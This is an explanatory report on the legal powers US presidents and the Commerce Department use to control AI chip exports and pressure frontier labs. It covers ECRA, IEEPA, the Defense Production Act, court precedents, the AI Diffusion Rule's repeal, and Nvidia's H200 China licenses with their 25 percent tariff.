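# Presidential power over AI chip exports and frontier AI labs in the United States

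## The three laws and the checks built into them

US presidents can decide which foreign buyers get advanced AI chips, and they can put legal pressure on the companies that build the most capable AI models. Most of this power comes from three laws: the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) and the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA). Congress wrote none of them with AI in mind, but since 2022 presidents of both parties have applied these laws, or related powers, to AI chips and AI companies.

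These powers matter because the industry is so concentrated. American companies, mainly Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, design most of the advanced chips used to train and run large AI models, although factories in Taiwan make most of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the leading frontier labs (developers of the most capable models), are also American. A foreign government or company that wants frontier computing power therefore usually needs American-designed chips, and one office in the Commerce Department can decide whether it gets any. American labs don't need an export license to buy chips at home, but they operate under American law and may sell to the US government, which gives a president other ways to pressure them.

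### Three grants of power

ECRA covers "dual-use" goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. Under its central section, the president "shall control" the export of items under U.S. jurisdiction, their re-export from one foreign country to another, and their transfer within a foreign country. Using this power requires a policy judgment but no emergency. The secretary of commerce makes that judgment on the president's behalf through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and administers the rules. BIS lists the controlled items and decides which destinations and buyers require an export license, which is government permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer. The Defense Department also has a large part in evaluating applications, as Casey explains in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. BIS sets the standard for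 judging them, which may be case-by-case review, in which officials weigh each application on stated criteria, or a presumption of denial, in which they refuse except in unusual circumstances. Some lawyers regard a presumption of denial as "effectively barring" the export, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

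American control over a chip made in a Taiwanese factory depends on how far "U.S. jurisdiction" extends. Foreign-made goods fall under it if they contain more than a minimal share of American content, and they can also fall under it because of how they were made. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS extended its controls in 2020 to any firm in the world that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei, and later widened that rule.

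BIS can also tighten or loosen export controls quickly. In 2025 it told makers of chip-design software that they needed licenses to sell in China. It dropped the requirement that July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. Under ECRA's policy section, officials may use this authority only to further all ten objectives that Congress listed, but those objectives are broad enough to support opposite policies. They include protecting American technology from unauthorized transfer, maintaining American scientific leadership and strengthening the country's industrial base. An official could cite them to justify freer chip sales, which some argue keep Chinese buyers reliant on American firms, or to justify restricting those sales, which others say fill gaps in China's own production.

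To use IEEPA, the president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad (*50 USC 1701*, U.S. Code). The president can then block or regulate a wide range of dealings in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, but only to deal with that threat. The Treasury Department administers most of the resulting sanctions. President Joe Biden relied on the act in 2023 for an order restricting American investment in advanced chips and certain kinds of AI in China. The procedural requirements are light, since the National Emergencies Act of 1976, also in the U.S. Code (2009), requires the president to send the declaration to Congress immediately and publish it. Casey and Rennack (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, report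 doubts about whether IEEPA's oversight provisions are strong enough for such broad powers.

The DPA applies to domestic industry. Title I lets the president issue priority orders, which companies must accept and fill before their other orders, and allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III lets the president fund production through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII lets the president collect information through assessments of the industrial base, according to The Conference Board, a business research group. The president can use Title I when national defense requires it, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) emphasizes the president's broad discretion to do what he or she "deems necessary or appropriate" for that purpose. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also make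 findings about scarcity. A 2012 executive order delegates most of these powers to the heads of departments, and a president can change those delegations alone. In September 2026 President Donald Trump let the Interior and Energy departments each use certain energy powers independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026).

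Presidents of both parties have stretched the idea of national defense. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration used the DPA to respond to COVID-19. Biden then used it for clean energy, and the second Trump administration used it for minerals and fossil fuels. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that a tool for wartime mobilization has become a way for presidents to subsidize favored industries. Other analysts consider this flexibility central to maintaining supplies of essential goods. Congress has been an inconsistent critic. Some members objected to the clean energy spending, while others had complained that Trump was too slow to invoke the act during the pandemic.

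### The chips

Most disputes over sales to China concern three Nvidia products, which are, from least to most capable, the H20, the H200 and the Blackwell generation. Nvidia designed the H20 in response to export controls. In October 2022 BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then made two versions for China, the A800 and H800, and cut the speed of data transfer between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second to stay below the legal threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In 2023 BIS restricted these versions too by also counting a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which is roughly its processing power for a given area. Nvidia followed with the H20, a modified H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory, which makes it well suited to inference (running a model after training). The H20 performs only about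 15 percent as many calculations per second as the H100.

The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. It was Nvidia's second-best AI chip in December 2025. Blackwell is the newer generation, and its B200 chip has more than twice the H200's processing speed. But Nvidia has also planned weaker Blackwell chips for the Chinese market, such as the B30, so permission to sell "a Blackwell chip" could be a small concession or a very large one.

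These redesigns are good evidence for giving an agency wide discretion. Nvidia adapted to the 2022 rule almost at once, BIS took about a year to respond, and Congress would probably have taken longer. But that discretion lets BIS both tighten and loosen technical thresholds without a vote in Congress.

### What the president holds and what Congress lends

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce and to lay taxes and duties, so a president who licenses chip exports is using authority that Congress has delegated. Such delegation is common. *National Emergency Powers* (Relyea, 2007) describes some 200 years of delegated emergency powers and the restraints on presidents who use them.

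The usual test for whether a president has gone too far comes from a case about steel. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike. The companies sued. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no such power. Later courts have relied less on the majority opinion than on a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, which sorts presidential acts into three categories:

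1. The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. Presidential power is then at its greatest, because it includes everything that Congress can delegate.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome depends on circumstances more than on abstract theory.
3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. Power is then at its "lowest ebb", and the president can rely only on powers that the Constitution places beyond Congress's control.

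Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and had declined. Other statutes allowed some seizures, but only on conditions Truman had not met. One was the DPA, which then included a power to requisition property. The government's lawyers told the Court that the DPA's procedures were too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let the requisition power expire in 1953, along with powers over prices, wages, labor disputes and credit, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

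Defenders of broad presidential discretion cite an older case about export controls, *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). In 1934 Congress authorized President Franklin Roosevelt to ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war with each other, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. He imposed one the same day. Prosecutors later charged Curtiss-Wright with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia, and the company argued that Congress had given the president too much of its own power. The Court disagreed, 7–1. Justice George Sutherland wrote that Congress may leave a president more discretion in foreign affairs than would be acceptable in domestic ones, and described the president as the "sole organ" of the nation in international relations. He also gave practical reasons that still carry weight, namely that presidents have confidential information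 and conduct negotiations that a public dispute could upset.

The reach of *Curtiss-Wright* is less clear than its language suggests. Congress had authorized the arms embargo, so the Court did not need to decide what a president may do alone or in defiance of a statute. Jackson made this point in *Youngstown*, and in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) the Court declined to read *Curtiss-Wright* as a grant of unbounded power. For chip exports, *Curtiss-Wright* and *Youngstown* mostly agree. ECRA is a broad delegation in foreign affairs, so an ordinary licensing decision falls in Jackson's first category and also gets the deference of *Curtiss-Wright*. A challenger has to show that the decision violated a specific condition in the statute. Orders to an American AI lab are harder for a president to defend because they look more like the steel seizure, which also involved a domestic company, a claim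 of national security, and statutes that set limits.

### Why Congress cannot easily take a power back

Congress could once supervise the authority it delegated by reserving a "legislative veto", which let one or both houses cancel an executive action without the president's signature. The Supreme Court struck down the practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge had suspended his deportation. The House of Representatives reversed that decision by its own resolution. The Court held that an act with legislative effect must pass both houses and go to the president for signature or veto. Justice Byron White, in dissent, counted nearly 200 other statutory provisions that the ruling would also invalidate.

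One of the laws affected was the National Emergencies Act, which had let the two houses end an emergency by a resolution that needed no presidential signature. In 1985 Congress replaced this with a joint resolution, which the president can veto like any bill. The mechanism works when the president agrees. Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency on April 10, 2023. In 2019, both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him, 248–181, fell 38 votes short of two-thirds.

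Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each house, which strongly favors the president. If every member votes, an override needs 67 of 100 senators and 290 of 435 representatives, so either 34 senators or 146 representatives can block it. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so 41 senators can stop a bill before it reaches the president.

An expiry date reverses this burden, because the power ends unless Congress acts to keep it. ECRA and IEEPA have no expiry date, but most of the DPA has had one from the beginning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In principle, a single house can let the act lapse by doing nothing. The act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. During the 2025 lapse, agencies could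 not issue new contracts with priority status, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, though they could arguably still place priority orders under existing ones.

In practice, the DPA's expiry date has led to little scrutiny. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950, and recent ones have been part of much larger bills. The National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy law, moved the date from January 30 to September 30, 2026. A stopgap spending law then moved it to December 11, 2026, in a single sentence (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed that law 90–6 and the House 370–48 (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). To object to the DPA, members would have had to vote against funding the government.

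The DPA Modernization Act would revise the law more thoroughly. It would confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, and would extend the DPA to September 2031. The bill cleared the House Financial Services Committee 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill. Its limit on Title I might be weaker than it looks, since the president declares national emergencies.

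### Who can go to court

Courts offer a check that needs no majority in Congress, but a plaintiff must have standing, which requires a concrete injury that the government's action caused and that a court can remedy. Disagreeing with a policy does not count, even for someone who believes that a chip sale endangers the whole country. A company that loses a sale because BIS refused a license has a clear injury. It is much harder to find someone with a clear injury when BIS approves a sale. The seller has little reason to sue, because it got all or enough of what it wanted and will need BIS's permission for the next shipment.

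Most challenges to federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. The act ordinarily requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, take public comment and explain its final choice. A court can strike down a rule that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's legal authority. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the APA does not cover the president personally, and Congress exempted most action under ECRA from it. Challengers can also invoke the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's rule that powers of vast economic or political importance need clear authorization from Congress.

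## The AI Diffusion Rule and the limits of court review

Nearly all of BIS's chip policy falls outside the APA because BIS makes it under ECRA. Officials can change the controls overnight without asking for public comment, and a company that objects has few grounds for a lawsuit. Between January 2025 and November 2026, BIS issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, announced that it would not enforce it, and then repealed most of it. It also extended its blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms, then suspended that rule six weeks later as part of a trade truce with China. A chip company that challenged any of these decisions in court would probably have lost.

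### How BIS changes a chip control

The Commerce Control List describes controlled items by their technical features. To restrict a type of chip, BIS adds or edits an entry, sets a performance threshold and decides which destinations require an export license. The change applies to every exporter, but drafting it takes time. The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese companies may be able to stockpile chips before a rule takes effect if they see signs that it is coming.

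BIS can act faster by sending one manufacturer a letter saying that a particular product now needs a license for a particular country. The requirement applies at once. BIS sent Nvidia such a letter about the A100 and H100 in August 2022, according to The Wire China, a news magazine. In 2025 it imposed a license requirement on the H20 too.

The Entity List restricts buyers rather than products. BIS can add a foreign company if it has reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company is acting against American national security or foreign policy interests. Suppliers then generally need a license to sell to it. The list covers only the parties it names, which leaves room for evasion. Huawei was already on the list in November 2020, when it sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium and reportedly moved some research teams there. BIS did not list Honor, which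 resumed working with American suppliers.

BIS can also control goods that never enter the United States. When the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, suppliers argued that their products were not American exports because they were not shipped from the United States. In 2020, BIS responded by extending the foreign direct product rule, which controls foreign goods made with American technology. This let it stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei.

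The Biden administration combined several of these methods in October 2022. The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that Biden had approved the plan by early that year. Officials hoped that Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, would join, but talks moved slowly, and Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100. In August, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan and China responded with large military exercises. BIS notified Nvidia that month. On October 7 it published general rules on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, with a presumption of denial for China and a foreign direct product rule to stop companies elsewhere from filling the gap. Japan and the Netherlands agreed to follow in January 2023.

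Neither the courts nor Congress delayed these rules, but other departments could still object. When BIS revised the rules in 2023, the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. Three other agencies and the White House refused, one person familiar with the debate told the magazine. This check depends on the president being willing to maintain it. By 2025, according to former officials, the National Security Council had lost much of its technical expertise, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was negotiating directly with Trump.

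### A worldwide rule, never enforced

On January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Officials feared that China was getting chips through third countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The rule therefore extended licensing to the whole world and divided countries into three tiers:

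- **Tier 1:** the United States and 18 close partners, which BIS exempted from licensing.
- **Tier 2:** most other countries, which could buy chips within limits on total computing power.
- **Tier 3:** China, Russia, North Korea and other adversaries, which faced a presumption of denial.

The rule expressed the Tier 2 limits in total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Each country had a general allocation of 790 million units through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100 chips. A buyer could also import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a license or any reduction in that allocation. Data center operators that met security standards could qualify for larger allocations of their own, reaching about 320,000 H100s in a single country by the end of 2027. A separate provision controlled the weights (the learned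 numerical parameters) of the most advanced closed AI models.

Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review." It was right about the process, since BIS asked for comments only when it published the rule. But companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until May 15, 2025, which gave the new administration time to abandon it.

Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it had told enforcement staff to ignore the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive." The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, points out in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the web version of the release said the department had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said it had "initiated" one. The wording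 mattered because a published rule remains law until the agency publishes another to remove it, and Commerce had not done that. A year after the press release, the Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. That law requires agencies to send new rules to both houses of Congress before they take effect, and gives Congress 60 days to disapprove them through special procedures. Commerce replied that it was at an early stage of repealing the AI Diffusion Rule, and that the announcement only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion.

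In May 2026 GAO accepted the first argument and rejected the second. It found that the repeal was not final but that the order not to enforce the rule was. That order applied to everyone and in practice removed every licensing duty the Diffusion Rule had created. GAO contrasted it with a 2023 policy that spared student borrowers some penalties for missed payments. Those borrowers still owed the money, and interest kept accruing. Commerce therefore had to submit its non-enforcement policy to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it had not done so. Submitting the policy would probably have changed little, because the president can veto a resolution of disapproval.

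On February 26, 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule to carry out the repeal, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, eighteen months after the press release, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule took effect on publication and gave the public 60 days to comment afterwards. It removed "most of" the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It kept a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing.

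The same document serves part of the Diffusion Rule's purpose with narrower controls. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, although most sales to American-owned companies there are exempt. They also need one to send these chips to any data center they know will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, equal to about 760 H100s.

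ECRA gives this authority to the commerce secretary, but other officials did the work. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" as its official term for AI.)

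The Diffusion Rule had restated some of BIS's older guidance, and Morrison Foerster describes a lack of clarity about whether those parts still applied after 18 months of non-enforcement. One dispute was over whether selling advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies required a license. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that it did, wherever the subsidiaries were located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that a gap in enforcement may have let such companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses for 18 months, though Trump administration officials disputed that any gap had existed.

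### The affiliates rule and the truce with China

On September 29, 2025, BIS tried to close a loophole in the Entity List. Its affiliates rule automatically applied the list's restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The Treasury Department had long used a similar test for financial sanctions. Exporters could no longer rely on the names on the list alone and had to investigate who owned their customers. Even this rule would not have covered a business sold outright, as Honor was, unless listed companies owned at least half of the buyer.

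The Affiliates Rule lasted six weeks. Trump met President Xi Jinping of China in Busan, South Korea, that autumn, and a White House fact sheet of November 1 announced a one-year suspension in exchange for Chinese concessions, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). BIS put the suspension into effect on November 10. It applied to affiliates in every country, so companies with no connection to China also benefited, as Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) points out. In return, China suspended a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need.

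The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the rule's one-year suspension by two months, to January 10, 2027. BIS had received public comments on the original rule but did not consider them in this decision. It said it would consider them in future rulemaking.

China also acted in two-month steps. It extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities from November 10 and linked the decision to September trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Its suspension of the metals ban now runs to January 27, 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). These short extensions keep pressure on both governments, but they leave exporters unsure whether they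 will soon have to recheck their customers' ownership.

Trading export controls for other concessions is probably legal. ECRA lists carrying out American foreign policy among the purposes of export controls, and securing critical minerals fits that purpose. It can also be good policy, since a control that hurts China gives American negotiators something to offer. But earlier administrations had refused to trade controls this way. Some former officials told journalists and congressional researchers that the new practice treats national security decisions as trade concessions. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that controls on AI chips "should not be up for negotiation." BIS also reportedly held back new controls during the 2025 tariff talks, which would mean that China benefited from the talks before either side had signed anything.

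### What the APA exemption removes

Section 4821(a) of Title 50 exempts all "functions exercised" under ECRA from the APA, with a few exceptions. The APA therefore does not require BIS to give notice of a rule, invite comments or wait before the rule takes effect, and companies cannot get ordinary APA review in court.

They can still bring constitutional claims and seek ultra vires review, a narrow inquiry into whether an official plainly exceeded their legal authority. Two July 2022 rulings by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, show how limited these options are.

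One came from an American company, FedEx. BIS had accused it of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts to listed recipients in France and Pakistan, and FedEx paid $500,000 to settle. It then sued over BIS's position that a carrier can be liable for helping an illegal export even if it did not know the export was illegal. FedEx argued that Congress had removed only APA review, so the court should examine BIS's reading of the law in the ordinary way. Judge Patricia Millett (2022), in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, rejected that argument and held that a challenger must show that the agency "plainly and openly crossed a congressionally drawn line in the sand." The trial court had also considered FedEx's due process claim, but it asked only whether the policy had a rational basis, and FedEx did not appeal its loss on that claim.

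*Changji Esquel* followed eleven days later, and the company challenging the government had a better argument. Changji Esquel runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the US government has found forced labor among Uyghurs and other minorities. BIS put the company on the Entity List in July 2020 for using forced labor, which it denies. ECRA requires the commerce secretary to list foreign parties that threaten the United States "pursuant to" one paragraph of the act, which covers weapons, terrorism, hostile military programs and critical infrastructure. Human rights are in a different paragraph, so the company argued that the secretary had no power to list it on that ground.

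In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), Judge Gregory Katsas set out three conditions for winning an ultra vires claim. Congress must not have expressly barred all court review, the challenger must have no other way to obtain review, and the agency must have violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. Changji Esquel failed the last condition. ECRA's paragraph on the Entity List did not mention human rights, but it did not forbid the secretary to consider them, and another clause lets the secretary take "any other action" necessary to carry out the act unless the law prohibits it. The court compared ultra vires claims to a "Hail Mary pass," a desperate long throw in American football, and added that judges owe the executive branch deference in foreign affairs.

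The court was deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, so it formally concluded only that the company would probably lose. But its reasoning has wide consequences for other challenges. If silence in the statute counts as permission, a challenger needs an explicit ban, and ECRA contains few. One of these bans, on fees for export licenses, became important when Nvidia agreed to share its China revenue with the government. Katsas also doubted that an agency acts ultra vires when it breaks its own regulations.

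### Could a chip company have won?

Nvidia would have had the best case against the Diffusion Rule itself. It could have shown an injury, since the rule capped its sales in most of the world, and argued that Congress designed ECRA to keep goods from dangerous users, whereas BIS had rationed exports to friendly countries. Under the APA, a court would have asked whether BIS had explained why one country's limit was 50,000 chips and not 100,000. Under ultra vires review, Nvidia would have needed a clause forbidding such limits, and BIS could have cited its express power to require licenses and the clause on "any other action." The major questions doctrine might have helped Nvidia argue that Congress had not clearly authorized a worldwide quota. But a court that followed *Changji Esquel* might have replied that Nvidia had to show a clear prohibition, not just a lack of authorization.

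The May 2025 announcement was more irregular and even harder to challenge. BIS disregarded its own regulation for 18 months, the kind of breach Katsas doubted courts could correct. Even under the APA, courts presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce the law, as the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Nvidia had no reason to sue, because it had wanted the rule gone. A data center company that had spent money preparing to qualify for a larger allocation might have been injured, but it probably had no legal claim.

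An exporter that lost a customer under the affiliates rule could have made a more precise objection. ECRA describes the Entity List as a list of foreign persons whom the government has "determined to be a threat," and the rule restricted thousands of companies without a separate finding about each. The exporter could have argued that a company's ownership doesn't amount to such a determination. But this is close to Changji Esquel's argument and would probably fail under the same clause, because nothing in ECRA forbids BIS to restrict companies by category. Suspending the rule injured almost nobody who could sue, since exporters regained their customers.

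The law has changed since 2022, but probably not enough to alter these results. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, argues that the decision creates particular risks for agencies that rely on broad terms such as "national security," as BIS does when it adds companies to the Entity List. But *Loper Bright* interpreted the APA, whose review provisions do not apply to most ECRA decisions. The D.C. Circuit also deferred to BIS partly because of a separate tradition of deference in foreign affairs. A chip company could ask a court to extend *Loper Bright* to ultra vires claims, but the court would have to make new law to do so.

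### Speed, secrecy and a narrower exemption

The best argument for the exemption is that advance notice can defeat a control. If BIS had proposed the October 2022 rules and taken comments for two months, Chinese companies could have spent that time buying A100s and ordering H100s. Nvidia might have had to supply them. According to the Congressional Research Service, Chinese regulators approved a merger in 2020 on the condition that Nvidia let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its graphics chips. Secrecy also protects negotiations with allies and intelligence about smuggling. A court order that blocks a control for a few weeks can do permanent damage, because the government cannot recall chips that have already left the country.

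These reasons apply much better to some decisions than to others. The Diffusion Rule gave companies four months' notice before most of its requirements began, so BIS had already accepted some risk of stockpiling and could have taken comments before settling the details. BIS rarely needs surprise when it loosens a control, but the exemption applies equally to those decisions. In January 2026, BIS used a final rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), to move some chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Secrecy also increases the risk of mistakes. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS under Biden, told The Wire China that officials had to keep updating the technical limits as their information changed. Chip designers and data center operators could have supplied some of that information earlier.

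Moloney objects that BIS keeps expanding what counts as a national security threat for the Entity List without clear justification. BIS's defenders can answer that threats change faster than statutes, and the history of Nvidia's redesigned chips supports them. But BIS could still respond to new threats if it had to explain its decisions.

Congress could return ECRA decisions to ordinary judicial review and still let BIS issue urgent controls without warning. The APA already exempts rules that involve a foreign affairs function from advance notice and comment, and it lets agencies skip those steps for good cause. A more cautious version would let judges decide independently whether BIS had exceeded its authority under the statute, but not whether its policy was wise. Changji Esquel would have had a serious case under that standard. Because exports may be impossible to reverse, Congress could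 also bar courts from suspending a control before a final judgment.

Companies could still lose under ordinary review. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman*, a 1993 export control case, the D.C. Circuit applied the APA and upheld the Commerce Department's view that it could penalize a company for causing a violation without knowing it. Millett later relied on that decision in ruling against FedEx.

Another option is to require BIS to take comments after issuing an urgent rule, then justify the rule by a fixed date or let it expire. BIS would then have had to answer the comments it received on the affiliates rule. A matching requirement for suspensions and non-enforcement policies would have forced Commerce to repeal the Diffusion Rule promptly or begin enforcing it. Neither reform would remove the standing requirement, which keeps most critics of looser controls out of court.

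## Nvidia's China licenses and the 25 percent payment

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. Nine months later it was ready to license sales of the H200, which performs more than six times as many calculations per second, if the government received a 25 percent payment. Neither decision required a vote in Congress. The payment is open to three serious legal objections, but a court may never rule on them, because the companies that pay also profit from the licenses.

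### From the H20 ban to the H200 deal

On April 9, 2025, BIS told Nvidia that it now needed a license to ship the H20 to China. Nvidia had few other customers for the chip. The company warned investors that it could lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold chips and purchase commitments, and eventually wrote off $4.5 billion.

The administration changed course three months later. On July 14, days after Huang met Trump, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to the agreement over rare-earth magnets and played down the risk by calling the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

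In August, newspapers reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. Trump confirmed the deal and said he had first asked for 20 percent. Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15 percent or more but had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia had sold no H20s to China in its latest quarter and forecast no sales there for the next, after Beijing reportedly pushed companies to avoid the chip, according to Capital Brief's *Nvidia modestly beats expectations, launches US$60b buyback, shares fall*.

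Trump then offered China a much better chip. On December 8, 2025, after his autumn meeting with Xi, he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent. The Congressional Research Service points out that he did not say what the 25 percent would be a share of. He promised AMD, Intel and other companies the same approach, but excluded Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their successors.

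The administration formalized the deal 37 days later. On January 14, 2026, Trump signed Proclamation 11,002, which imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips. The next day BIS published the rule that moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Both took effect immediately.

### How the government collects its share

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia could most easily ship it straight to China. The new rules make it send the chips through the United States instead:

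1. BIS offers case-by-case review only for chips that leave from the United States. Shipments to China from anywhere else still face a policy of denial, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026).
2. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips to confirm that they fall within BIS's technical limits.
3. When the chips enter the country, the importer pays a tariff of 25 percent of their value.

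Importers can usually recover nearly all the duty on goods they later export, through a refund called duty drawback. The proclamation denies drawback on these chips. Otherwise, Nvidia could have reclaimed almost the whole payment once the chips left for China.

The tariff rests on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of a product after the Commerce Department finds that those imports threaten national security. Commerce opened an investigation into semiconductors in April 2025. It found that American factories could not meet the country's commercial and defense needs, but had not published its report by March 2026. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centers, startups, research, consumer products and public agencies, and lets the commerce secretary add more exemptions. *A Mixed Bag of Chips* (2026), from the law firm WSGR,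 describes the tariff as a way for the government to "obtain a cut of permitted sales."

As a hypothetical example, suppose a company sells 100,000 chips to China for $30,000 each, or $3 billion in total. The payment depends on the kind of charge and on the value that the company declares at the American border:

| Charge | Calculation | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 percent of revenue, as in the August 2025 deal | 15% × $3 billion | $450 million |
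| 25 percent tariff, chips declared at $30,000 | 25% × $3 billion | $750 million |
| 25 percent tariff, chips declared at $20,000 | 25% × $2 billion | $500 million |

The declared value could be lower than the final price if, for example, the importer buys the chips from a manufacturer or affiliate before reselling them to China. The tariff is also due when the chips arrive in the United States, even if China later refuses to let them in, whereas a revenue share is due after a sale.

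### What reached China

US approval led to few sales at first. In January, Chinese customs officials reportedly had orders to block the H200 (Tom's Hardware, *Trump introduces 25% tariff on export of chips*). By May, the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Yet in July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

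ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 chips each, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Their American licenses reportedly allowed up to 100,000 each, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). In late August, Nvidia still forecast no data center revenue from China (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, 2026).

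That forecast proved too low. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended October 25, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). But on November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said shipments had stopped and the company had no current plans to resume them.

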